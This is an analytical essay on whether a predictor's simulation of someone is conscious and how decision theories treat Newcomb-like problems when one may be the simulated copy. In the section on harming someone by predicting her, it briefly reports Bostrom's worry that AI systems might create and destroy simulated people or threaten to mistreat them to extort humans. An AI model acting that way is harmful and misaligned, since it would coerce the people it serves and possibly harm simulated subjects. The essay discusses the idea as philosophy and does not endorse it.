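Chalmers replies that the man in the room is like the demon, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing. Fires and digestion aren't organisational invariants, but he has argued that minds are. Some things do survive simulation, since a simulated pocket calculator really adds. So the comparison with fires and storms can't settle the dispute, because people will accept it only if they already think that minds depend on particular materials.

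### Lerchner's mapmaker

A more ambitious argument is that computation can't produce experience because computation is only a way of describing physical processes. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls it a "mapmaker-dependent description". Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but writes that the argument is his own and not necessarily his employer's. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. A circuit may settle near 0 or 5 volts, but nothing in it bears the label 0 or 1.
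2. Many slightly different voltages count as one symbol only because someone treats them as one. Lerchner calls this alphabetisation.
3. Whoever does this needs concepts for the symbols to stand for, and concepts come from experience. Lerchner calls such a being a mapmaker.
4. So computation exists only where a being with experiences has already supplied the symbols.
5. So computation can't be what gives rise to experience.

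He illustrates the second step with a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series represents a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which combines two claims. The first is that the voltages aren't about share prices until someone uses them that way, and the second is that someone must also group the voltages. Lerchner is probably right about the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. In the lamp with a push-button, the latch stays open or closed despite small disturbances, and the next press has the same effect however tight the spring is. The lamp's behaviour sorts a huge number of physical conditions into two kinds, even if nobody calls them "even" and "odd". Lerchner accepts that circuits have such stable states but denies that they amount to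 an alphabet. Chalmers's account requires only states that differ in what they cause, so it doesn't need an alphabet.

Even if the second step were true, the conclusion would not follow. The people who built the predictor have experiences, and they decided which voltages stand for 0 and 1, so the machine meets the condition in the fourth step. At most, the argument would show that computation did not produce the first experience in history, but a computation that depends on people could still produce new experiences.

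Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, so whatever the computation represents has no effect on the machine. But the same argument would apply to neurons, which also fire when a voltage crosses a threshold. He would answer that an organism's experience is the physical process itself. A computationalist can say the same about the chip, so the two sides still disagree about which physical processes are experiences.

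Lerchner objects to gradual replacement because a chip copies a neuron's electrical signals but not its life. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a real heart does. The warning is fair, because if hormones influence thought, the chips have to reproduce that influence. Chalmers allows for this by saying that surgeons should also replace any other kind of cell that plays a part. Lerchner adds that the qualia don't fade, because the surgeons have simply removed their basis, but this doesn't explain what Maria experiences when half her neurons have been replaced.

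Lerchner concludes that more capable AI will still be a tool without feelings, and that giving it cameras and limbs won't change this. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical makeup.

### Organisation that belongs to the machine

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept part of this complaint. They agree that a computation can't produce a mind if it exists only in somebody's interpretation. They therefore require the computation to rest on distinctions that the system has in its own right, and those distinctions to show up in how the system responds when someone intervenes in it. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply this to simulated brains by separating four relations that people often run together:

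| Relation to Maria's brain | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for her brain's |
| Implementation | Some matching of states preserves the transitions, for all relevant inputs |
| Realisation | The same, and the matched states are real causal distinctions in the machine |
| Duplication | The machine also has the same physical make-up as her brain |

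Some argue that consciousness depends on realisation. A simulation may also be a realisation, so calling something a simulation doesn't show that it isn't conscious.

They also want the comparison to cover a system's inner workings, not only its answers. Their example is a device with two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1. At every step x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, reversed if the input is 1. The output is x. Another device gives the same outputs without reusing any switch, because it has a fresh pair for every step, connected in a chain. Suppose that everything starts at 0, every input is 0, and someone jams a switch:

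| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of either device, undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the two-switch device with y jammed at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the chain with its first y jammed at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first device, the same part implements y at every step, so jamming it affects every step. To get the same effect in the chain, you would have to jam several switches. You can't distinguish the devices by testing their inputs and outputs, but on Kanai and Ma's account they have different organisations. A predictor that used a chain or a table could therefore match all of Maria's answers and still lack the organisation her experiences depend on. Kanai and Ma also exclude machinery that stays idle throughout a run, as in Maudlin's Olympia.

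Their main theorem is that if a conscious property depends only on this kind of organisation, any system that realises the organisation has the property. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions. The theorem is useful because it shows that critics have to name something that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks.

Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical hardware. Kanai and Ma report that Findlay and colleagues used the theory in 2024 to argue that a computer could simulate another system with perfect functional equivalence without having its experiences. Kanai and Ma reply that the hardware's components may not be the right units to examine. They also don't accept the theory's claim that consciousness can exist at only one level of detail in a system.

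But they have no rule of their own for choosing the level. This does not affect their theorem, which takes the level as given, but it matters a great deal for Maria, because she and Leila have the same organisation at a coarse enough level.

### Metabolism

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and S. J. Nasuto defend Lerchner's conclusion and extend it to mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's. Mechanists say computation is a real feature of certain physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto answer that if a brain and a chip can run the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it.

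This argument proves too much. Any two storms also belong to an abstract type, and meteorologists decide how to define it, but the storms don't depend on meteorologists. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness requires metabolic closure, which a system has if its chemical reactions keep producing the components that carry them out. Bacteria and whales both have this property, so it is also an abstract type, and the same point applies to it.

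Their positive view is that things can go well or badly for an organism because it dies if it stops maintaining itself. A robot has no such stake in what happens to it, however well it behaves. They describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by a living network of rat neurons in a dish. The robot showed no sign of understanding or agency, and they take this to show that living tissue isn't enough without the organisation of a whole living body. A computationalist wouldn't expect understanding or agency either, since the network lacks the organisation of a rat's brain, so the experiment doesn't favour either side.

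They also point out that a neuron's firing depends on its energy supply, and that the molecule that carries this energy also acts as a chemical signal. A simulation of Maria could include all of this, including a simulated need for food. Bishop and Nasuto would say that nothing is at stake in simulated hunger, because the computer will be fine whether or not the simulated Maria eats. A computationalist would say that something is at stake for her, and neither side has an observation that would settle the disagreement.

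Bishop and Nasuto report an argument by Ganesh (2026) that people classify artificial systems as conscious only by assuming that the right computation is enough, so such systems can't be evidence for that assumption. Every being that we know to be conscious on other grounds has both the computation and a living body. This is a serious problem for the claim that the right computation is enough, but it is just as serious for the claim that metabolism is what matters.

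### Three kinds of predictor

These views differ over whether it even matters how the predictor makes its forecast:

| View | Complete simulation of Maria | Model of her decision procedure alone | Proof about the procedure's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right causal organisation is enough | A subject, if the machine's parts affect one another as her brain's do | Probably no subject, unless the procedure takes in most of her mind | Probably no subject |
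| Organisation is enough if it is the machine's own | A subject, if the match holds at the right level of detail | A subject only if that level is very coarse | Probably no subject |
| Consciousness needs a particular physical make-up | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware |

On the last view, which program the hardware runs makes no difference in itself. If the hardware did support experiences, nothing suggests they would be those of a woman looking at two boxes. Lerchner and Searle therefore allow that the predictor could contain a subject, but they give Maria no reason to think she might be that subject.

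On the first two views, a full simulation is a good candidate and the other methods are poor ones. A model that only compares $990,000 with $11,000 has nothing corresponding to sight, memory or worry. A proof that skips the calculation has even less in common with the agent. A human predictor has experiences while working on the proof, but they are the predictor's experiences, not the agent's.

### Whether an accurate model must be conscious

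In an online exchange between Wei Dai and other readers of MacAskill's critique of FDT, one suggestion was that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious, whether or not it is an explicit simulation. This would remove the distinctions above. The suggestion answers a possible objection to Dai's argument that someone facing a predictor might not know whether she is a simulation. The objection is that the predictor may be able to forecast her choice without simulating her.

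Whether this suggestion is plausible depends on what the model has to predict accurately. If it only has to predict Maria's choice of boxes, the suggestion is false, because a rule that reads "Maria: one box" can do that perfectly without containing a subject.

Even a model that is right about everything Maria would say or do in any situation may not be a subject. A large enough version of Block's table could list all her responses, and Chalmers explicitly allows that a giant lookup table could behave like a person without having a mind.

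The suggestion is more plausible if the model must also correctly represent each state of her brain and how that state would change if someone interfered with it. Such a model has to represent nearly everything that a simulation represents. But then the claim hardly differs from computational sufficiency, and it has the same critics. It also no longer covers predictors that take shortcuts, which were the reason for making it.

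Conversely, a simulation can be conscious without being accurate. Chalmers concedes that a digital simulation of a brain might not reproduce exactly what the person does on a given occasion, because small random disturbances affect real brains. This supports Neal's suspicion that a conscious simulation of someone could still choose differently from her.

A weaker version of the suggestion is reasonable. Neal argues that a predictor may have to simulate changeable people to be almost never wrong about them. But that is a claim about how hard people are to predict, and a predictor probably would not have to simulate someone as methodical as Maria.

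### Harming someone by predicting her

If a simulation is a subject, a prediction can harm the person in it. The harm in Newcomb's problem is fairly mild. For a few minutes the simulated Maria hopes for a million dollars she can never spend, and then the predictor switches her off. But suppose a kidnapper wants to know whether Maria would reveal a password under torture, and finds out by simulating her torture. He might learn that she would never talk and leave the real Maria alone, but if computational sufficiency is true, he has still tortured someone.

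The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of wrong "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worried that AI systems might run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of people to better understand human psychology, then destroy the simulations once they were no longer useful. He points out that the harm would happen inside the machine, where people don't normally look for a project's side effects. He also considers that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated people to extort people outside the machine.

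Whether switching off the simulation is a further harm depends on how we count people. Soares's notes imply that exact duplicates are one person. On that view, if the simulation stops before its experiences differ from Maria's, the real Maria carries on from the same state and nobody's life has ended, although any pain in the simulation was still real. Kanai and Ma would count two conscious processes, one of which has stopped for good. They would also count two if the kidnapper ran the torture twice, whereas Kosoy denies that there is any such number.

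In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way for an AI to model people without creating any, even if the problem of consciousness is still unsolved. He wanted a test that takes a computation and returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless computations, but it must never return "not a person" for a computation that is a person. The AI would run only the computations labeled "not a person". This is a much easier goal than a full theory of consciousness, because the test can return "don't know" for every difficult case.

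Designing a test that is both safe and useful isn't trivial, though, since a test that never clears anything is safe but useless. Clearing all short programs isn't safe, because a program of a few lines can generate every possible program and run them all, a little at a time. Given enough time and memory, it would run Maria. A predictor using universal induction would have the same problem if it actually ran every program it weighs. A test based on size would therefore have to limit a computation's memory and running time as well as its program's length.

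Applying the test also requires choosing between theories. On Lerchner's view, it could find that no program is a subject, and he presents this as a relief because people could then stop worrying about AI welfare and concentrate on other risks. But using his argument to conclude that a full simulation of Maria is not a subject would mean relying on the doubtful second step, and if that step is wrong, the mistake could harm the person in the simulation. Anyone who only wants to set up Newcomb's problem can easily avoid this risk by using a questionnaire, since the predictor has to do only slightly better than chance.

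## Working out the choice when you may be the predicted copy

Suppose the predictor simulates Maria in full, the simulation is a subject, and nothing in its experience reveals where it is. When Maria looks at the two boxes, she can't rule out that she is the simulation. This gives her a reason to take one box even if she follows CDT, because if she is the simulation, her choice will cause the forecast.

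### What a chance of being the copy is worth

Aaronson reached this conclusion in 2005 from his definition of "you". Neal published it in 2006 in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He mentions in a footnote that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected.

The calculation needs a self-locating credence, which is a degree of belief about which of several similar beings one is, or which of several similar places or times one is in. Let c be Maria's credence that she is the copy.

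1. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. The real Maria will then be $1,000,000 richer, whatever she chooses.
2. If she is the real Maria, the forecast is already made, and taking one box costs her $1,000.
3. The advantage of taking one box is therefore c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000.

If c is one half, taking one box is ahead by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The two options are equally good when 1,000c = 1 − c, so c = 1/1,001. Taking one box is therefore better even if Maria thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that she is in the predictor.

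This argument doesn't require backward causation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post that makes the same case, says that the predictor scans the agent, runs the simulation, sees what the simulated agent chooses, and fills the box or leaves it empty. The real agent chooses after that. In a comment under the post, Neal compares Maria to someone who knows from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but doesn't know whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Nobody thinks this kind of ignorance is a problem for CDT.

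Neal also answers one of Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes, which is that a friend who could see into them would certainly advise it. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, since the predictor may have simulated you without him, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend one box. The second half of this reply works only if the friend is also unsure whether he is being simulated, because a friend who knew he was outside the predictor would still recommend both boxes.

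The argument also differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's. Under FDT, a single decision settles both the forecast and the act, so with a perfect predictor, taking one box yields $999,000 more than taking both. In the simulation argument, Maria is either in the simulation or in the real world and affects only what happens there, so her expected gain is half as large.

### A predictor that simulates half the time

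Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether this approach can always bring CDT into line with the ex ante optimal policy, given suitable self-locating credences. A policy is a way of choosing, which may include choosing at random, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one that looks best before the agent enters the decision problem. They measure "best" as EDT would, by the outcome to expect given that the agent has the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take one box.

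One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time, so the expected value of taking one box is $750,000 and that of taking both is $251,000. The predictor might toss a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates Maria and fills the box only if she takes that box alone. It is right half the time on heads and always on tails.

How confident should Maria be that she is the simulation? Her position resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? People give two main answers, and both carry over to Maria:

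- Halfing: she was going to wake up (or face the boxes) however the coin landed, so she has learned nothing about it. Tails keeps its probability of 1/2. On tails there are two Marias, so her credence in being the copy is 1/4.
- Thirding: if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Maria has three possible positions (real on heads, real on tails, simulated on tails), and each comes up equally often, so her credence in being the copy is 1/3.

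Neal favours thirding, partly because of a bet. At each awakening, Beauty can take a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. If they judge each bet separately, a thirder will accept, since 2/3 × $2 is more than 1/3 × $3, but a halfer will refuse.

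Against the 75% predictor, a halfer and a thirder both have a credence in being the copy that is far above the break-even value of 1/1,001. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff, by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder. They choose differently only when the predictor is very weak. Let t be the probability that it simulates Maria. A thirder's credence in being the copy is t/(1 + t), so she breaks even at t = 0.001, which is also where the ex ante optimal policy changes. A halfer's credence is t/2, so she breaks even at about t = 0.002. If t is 0.0015, the best policy is to take one box, but a halfer who follows CDT takes both.

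Cooper and colleagues therefore build on generalised thirding, which makes the agent's credence in each position proportional to how often she can expect to occupy it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT with these credences permits every ex ante optimal policy, as long as everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of her.

### A twin who consults three copies

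Other people are rarely exact copies, so Cooper and colleagues turn to a harder case. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must either cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora faces the decision on two separate awakenings, with a drug that stops her remembering the first, and a single defection is enough to incriminate Dorothea. Dorothea's payoffs are:

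| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea is better off by 2 if she defects, whatever Theodora does. But the twins reason alike, so if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This odd formula describes what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two awakenings, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by generalised thirding, Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

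CDT permits a policy if, when Dorothea expects all her copies to follow it, no act looks better to her than the ones the policy might select. Three policies pass:

| Probability of cooperating | Dorothea's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The list includes the best possible policy, as Cooper and colleagues wanted, but it also includes the worst, which is to cooperate about 36% of the time.

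Defecting with certainty meets the definition because a lone cooperator can't change a majority. If Dorothea is a simulation and expects the other two simulations in her group to defect, nothing she does will affect Theodora. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. So she defects, as does every copy that reasons this way. If she expects to cooperate with probability 0.36, the expected gain from swinging a majority equals the expected loss from cooperating, so CDT permits either act. This balance is unstable, since cooperating would look better if she expected to cooperate slightly more often, but the definition doesn't require stability.

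The right credences therefore aren't enough to lead Dorothea to the best policy, because CDT permits others too. The obvious way to choose among the permitted policies is to compare their payoffs ex ante, but if she is willing to do that, it is unclear what CDT and the copies contribute. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem when the box depends on one simulated choice. The advantage of taking one box is then the same whatever Maria expects her other self to do, so CDT permits only one-boxing.

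### Dependence that no simulation reproduces

Some kinds of dependence can't come from watching simulated choices. Suppose Theodora is supposed to cooperate with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that Dorothea cooperates. Theodora would then be certain to cooperate if Dorothea tossed a fair coin, and certain to defect if Dorothea always did the same thing. She can't manage this by running N simulations of Dorothea and looking at the results. If Dorothea always defects, all N simulations defect, so Theodora must defect whenever she sees N defections. But if Dorothea tosses a fair coin, Theodora will see N defections with probability 1/2ᴺ, however large N is, and will then defect when she was supposed to be certain to cooperate.

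Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce how another system's behaviour depends on the agent's policy if and only if that dependence is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. If the dependence is only continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the policy never make the other system's behaviour jump, enough simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes.

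They also offer a method that dispenses with simulations, which they call "generalised generalised thirding". It concerns what happens when the agent's policy changes slightly. Each part of the world that depends on the agent gets a weight, ρ (rho), and a translation rule, τ (tau), which gives the behaviour that each of her acts would produce there. Let F(π) be that part's behaviour when her policy is π. The weight and rule must be chosen so that, if she shifts her policy a small fraction ε of the way towards an act a,

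F(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(a) − F(π)).

As she moves towards the act, the other system moves towards the translated act ρ times as fast. Her credence that she is that system is then proportional to ρ multiplied by the number of times she expects it to act.

For the 75% predictor, one suitable choice is to give the forecast a weight of 1 and use a rule that turns "one box" into a 75% chance of a full box and "two boxes" into a 25% chance. The real Maria also has a weight of 1, so her credence in being the forecast is 1/2. If she is the forecast, taking one box raises the chance of the million by 50 percentage points. The expected payoff of taking one box is therefore higher by 1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500. This calculation uses no details of how the predictor works.

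The main theorem covers any dependence that is differentiable, and so has no jumps or sharp corners. With these credences, CDT permits a policy if and only if the slope of the ex ante expected payoff at that policy isn't positive in the direction of any act. The best policy always passes this test, since a positive slope would mean that a better policy existed. Lower peaks also pass, and so can the flat bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero, as in Dorothea's case.

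### Poisoned wine and matching coins

The theorem fails when the dependence can jump. Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a demon predicted whether there was any chance at all that she would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. She values good wine at 1, abstaining at 0 and being poisoned at −100. The best policy is never to drink. But suppose she expects to follow it:

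1. The wine is then safe.
2. If she is the demon's forecast, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway.
3. If she is the real agent, drinking safe wine is better than leaving it.
4. So CDT tells her to drink.

This holds whatever reasonable credences she has. Cooper and colleagues require only that she give some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, treat that copy's act as following hers, and give no credence to situations that can't arise.

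The trouble comes from the jump in the chance of poison. If, for small probabilities, the chance of poison were instead a thousand times the chance of drinking, the best policy would be to drink about once in 202,000 times, and CDT could permit it. A predictor that watches a fixed number of simulated choices can't produce a jump, since it would usually miss a one-in-a-million drinker. To produce one, the demon would have to read the agent's program or something like it. This result therefore does little to weaken the original argument, in which Maria worries about a simulation.

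Another limitation, which affects that argument more directly, is that all the theorems assume that copies randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show what can happen when they don't, using a game in which you can buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box that your copy didn't buy, or in a random one if your copy bought nothing. If you and your copy toss separate coins, you should buy at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If your coins always match, you will always buy the empty box, so the best policy is to buy nothing. CDT rules out that policy because, if you expect both of you to buy nothing, each box has an even chance of holding $3, and the real you would expect to profit from buying one.

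The detailed copy that Aaronson imagined would be in the matching position. If Maria "randomises" by counting the letters in a counsellor's name, her simulation will count the same letters. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where she has no reason to randomise, but the general theorems can fail specifically for the most faithful simulations.

### Credences about nobody

It is unclear what it means for Maria to have a credence of 1/2 in being a forecast if the predictor simulates no one. To justify the credence, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps whether she should identify with something depends only on how it behaves or functions. If so, she should treat a prediction that is sure to match her act as an exact copy of herself. By that standard the rule "Maria: one box" would be a copy of her, but nobody could find herself being that rule.

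The numbers themselves suggest that these credences are a way of keeping accounts. Here are three ways to model the same 75% predictor, all using thirding:

| Model of the predictor | Credence in being a copy | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates Maria on tails and guesses on heads | 1/3 | $332,667 |
| Always simulates her once, then reverses the result a quarter of the time | 1/2 | $249,500 |
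| As in the row above, but runs two more simulations and ignores them | 3/4 | $124,750 |

In each row, the advantage multiplied by the expected number of Marias, real and simulated, is $499,000, the ex ante difference between the two policies. Adding copies lowers the advantage but leaves this product unchanged. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a dependence that fits one number of simulations also fits any larger number, and generalised generalised thirding likewise allows infinitely many choices of weights. If Maria knows which of the three machines she faces, her credence can be a belief about where she is. If she knows only that the predictor is right 75% of the time, that accuracy doesn't determine her credence, and if the predictor actually uses a questionnaire, the simulated Marias in all three rows don't exist.

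Two features of the method make it even harder to read these credences as beliefs. First, it lets an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from hers. Cooper and colleagues want this because twins with differently coloured shoes may still choose alike, and CDT may miss the best policy if each twin considers only the positions that match what she sees. But a woman looking at her own red shoes knows that she isn't the twin in blue ones. Second, the calculation always uses Dorothea's prison sentence, never Theodora's, even if Dorothea has most of her credence in being Theodora. Someone who really thought she was probably Theodora would presumably care how long Theodora spent in prison.

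The accounts also depend on what one assumes about dependence. The man in Nozick's story could, mathematically, treat the disease gene as depending on his policy. He would then give some credence to being the gene, and under CDT he should give up scholarship for baseball. As with the bridge transform, he has to decide whether the gene depends on his choice in the relevant way before he can assign the credences.

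### Copies that care only about themselves

Even when the predictor contains someone, she may not care what happens outside. A simulated Maria will never spend the million, so she may see no reason to earn it for somebody else. The original versions of the argument assume she has one. Neal supposes that the copy has sympathy for the real you, or that you were planning to give the money to a good cause anyway. Aaronson, replying to a comment on his post, stipulates that your goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and admits that the theory may fail there. The theorems about ex ante optimal policies also rely on it, since they give the agent the same goals wherever she is.

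However, the copy needs to care only slightly about the original for one-boxing to be the better choice. Suppose that Maria, if she is the copy, values a dollar for the original at s times what she would value a dollar of her own if she were real. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, taking one box is better when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means s must be greater than 0.001. Most people would give up a dollar to get a stranger $999, and a copy who would do the same for the original cares enough.

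For someone with no sympathy at all, the objection succeeds. If she is the copy, she gains nothing either way, and if she is real, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. She therefore takes both, and because her copy does the same, she finds the opaque box empty. Before the game she would have liked to bind her copy to take one box, but a selfish copy who follows CDT has no reason to honour that wish once she exists. The copy might also prefer to go on deliberating if she expects the predictor to switch her off as soon as she answers.

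An unselfish copy also needs to know how the predictor will use her answer. She has only its word that it rewards one-boxers, and it may be simulating her for a different game, in which it fills the box for people who take both. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, taking one box is still better as long as she is more than 50.05% confident that the real game has the rules she has heard. Her trust in the predictor's record doesn't automatically justify even that much confidence, because if she is the copy, her memory of that record might be part of the set-up.

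### One mind in two places

Soares would reject the selfish copy's question, because he counts exact duplicates as one "you" until they observe something different. In *Notes on can you control the past*, he compares this to covering a tossed coin with your hand in a quantum-mechanical universe where both results occur. He thinks that until you look, there is no answer to whether you are the person who will see heads or the one who will see tails, even if the coin is heavily biased. If the same is true of Maria and her simulation, they are one person at the moment of choosing, so the selfish copy isn't enriching someone else.

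But then Maria's credence of one half isn't about anything either, because she is in both places and so isn't ignorant of where she is. Neal takes the opposite view in his comment on the post. He says that if we treat the real and simulated people as two people who make two decisions, CDT works unchanged.

The two views agree about when Maria should take one box. Suppose a predictor simulates her exactly with probability t and otherwise guesses. On Neal's view, with thirding, she breaks even at t = 0.001. On Soares's view, a simulation doesn't add another person she might be, so she has no reason to raise the probability of a simulation above t. But if there is one, choosing one box takes effect twice, filling the box in the simulation and giving up the $1,000 outside it. The advantage of taking one box is therefore t × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is also zero at t = 0.001. The extra chance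 of being the copy on Neal's view corresponds to the extra effect of the choice on Soares's.

Whether the simulation adds an experience is a different matter. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and gives three main arguments for Duplication:

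- Copying a brain that is in severe pain seems wrong, but on Unification it would add no pain. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible brain state already occurs somewhere, so on Unification we could never cause any pain at all.
- In such a universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K and others, through error, as 3.1 K. Our own reading is evidence because accurate readings are far more common. If identical experiences counted only once, they would not be more common.
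- On Unification, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that already existed in a distant galaxy.

The infinite universe makes Unification look very implausible, although the argument about pain mixes the question of how many experiences exist with the question of how much they are worth. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that two identical streams of experience exist but aren't worth twice as much as one. Someone who believed that could accept Duplication and still think that making the second copy is less wrong than making the first. The argument about evidence is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what experiences are worth.

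Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines slicing a computer's wires and components in half lengthways while it runs a conscious program. He concludes that the second experience begins when someone slides insulation between the halves, because each half could then respond to different inputs without the other. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle changes nothing, and by the time the halves are moved apart, they already work separately. His view also suggests an answer to Neal's puzzle about a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. There is one experience if the paired results merge after each small step, and there are two if the runs stay separate for long enough. Between these cases, Bostrom argues, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences, which would leave a thirder unsure how many Marias to count.

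Bostrom sets personal identity aside and allows that one person might have two identical experiences at once. He and Soares could therefore both be right. The simulated Maria would then be the same person as the real one but have her own experience, which ends when the predictor stops. Whether a selfish Maria should take one box depends on what she is selfish about. If she cares about the person, taking one box will get her the million. If she cares only about her current experience, and that experience is in the predictor, she will get nothing whichever boxes she takes.

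## Choosing when what you see contradicts the prediction

In Newcomb's problem, Maria can't see what the predictor forecast. If she could, the claim that she may be inside the predictor would matter even more, because it would give her a reason to doubt what she sees.

### Paying for what you already have

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it forecast that Maria would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that box full. She sees the million. CDT and EDT favour taking both boxes, since she knows what is in them. FDT favours taking only the million, because people who would take both almost never see it. Schwarz thinks taking both is rational, although he grants that most people who do so leave with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million.

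The thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. Maria is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver who reads people extremely well will take her to town only if he foresees that she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. Once she is at the cash machine, paying gains her nothing. If she follows CDT or EDT, she would keep the money, so the driver would foresee this and leave her in the desert.

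### A bomb in the left box

FDT looks sensible in these two cases because its followers end up rich or alive. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb, in which following FDT is fatal.

Maria must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated Maria to find out which box she would choose. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor made only one mistake in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts, and left a note saying that she expected Maria to take Right and so had put the bomb in Left. Maria is happy. She is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again, so she would gain nothing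 from a reputation for taking Left.

CDT and EDT favour Right. According to MacAskill, FDT favours Left, because if Maria's procedure had the output "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100.

He thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should obey, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The rule is that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would be worth to you, you should choose the act worth most. One could object that nobody should be completely certain about the world, but he answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

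The case for Left comes from comparing policies before Maria has seen anything:

- If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and pay $100.
- If her policy is to take Left, she will almost certainly find an empty box and pay nothing, but she has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death.

If she values her life at V dollars, the second policy costs her V/10²⁴ dollars on average, which is less than $100 unless V is at least 10²⁶. If V is $10 million, the average cost is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, so Left is by far the better policy.

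A commenter, Vaniver, gave a less gruesome example under MacAskill's essay. A predictor offers Maria a bet on a fair coin that wins her $2 or loses her $1. Either side can refuse to pay after losing, but the predictor will pay only if it predicts that Maria would pay if she lost. She therefore gains 50 cents on average if she is someone who would pay, and nothing otherwise. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, however, she should refuse to pay once she has lost the toss.

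This shows that people who follow the principle do badly when others can predict them. MacAskill can accept that, because he distinguishes the right act from the right sort of person to be. On his view, Maria should want to be someone who pays the driver, but paying is still the wrong act once she has reached town.

### Whether Maria could be the simulation

Another defence of Left is compatible with Guaranteed Payoffs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, argues that Maria can't know whether she is the real Maria or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left burns nobody and gives the real Maria an empty box. Guaranteed Payoffs applies only if she is certain about her situation, so it doesn't apply to her if the post is right.

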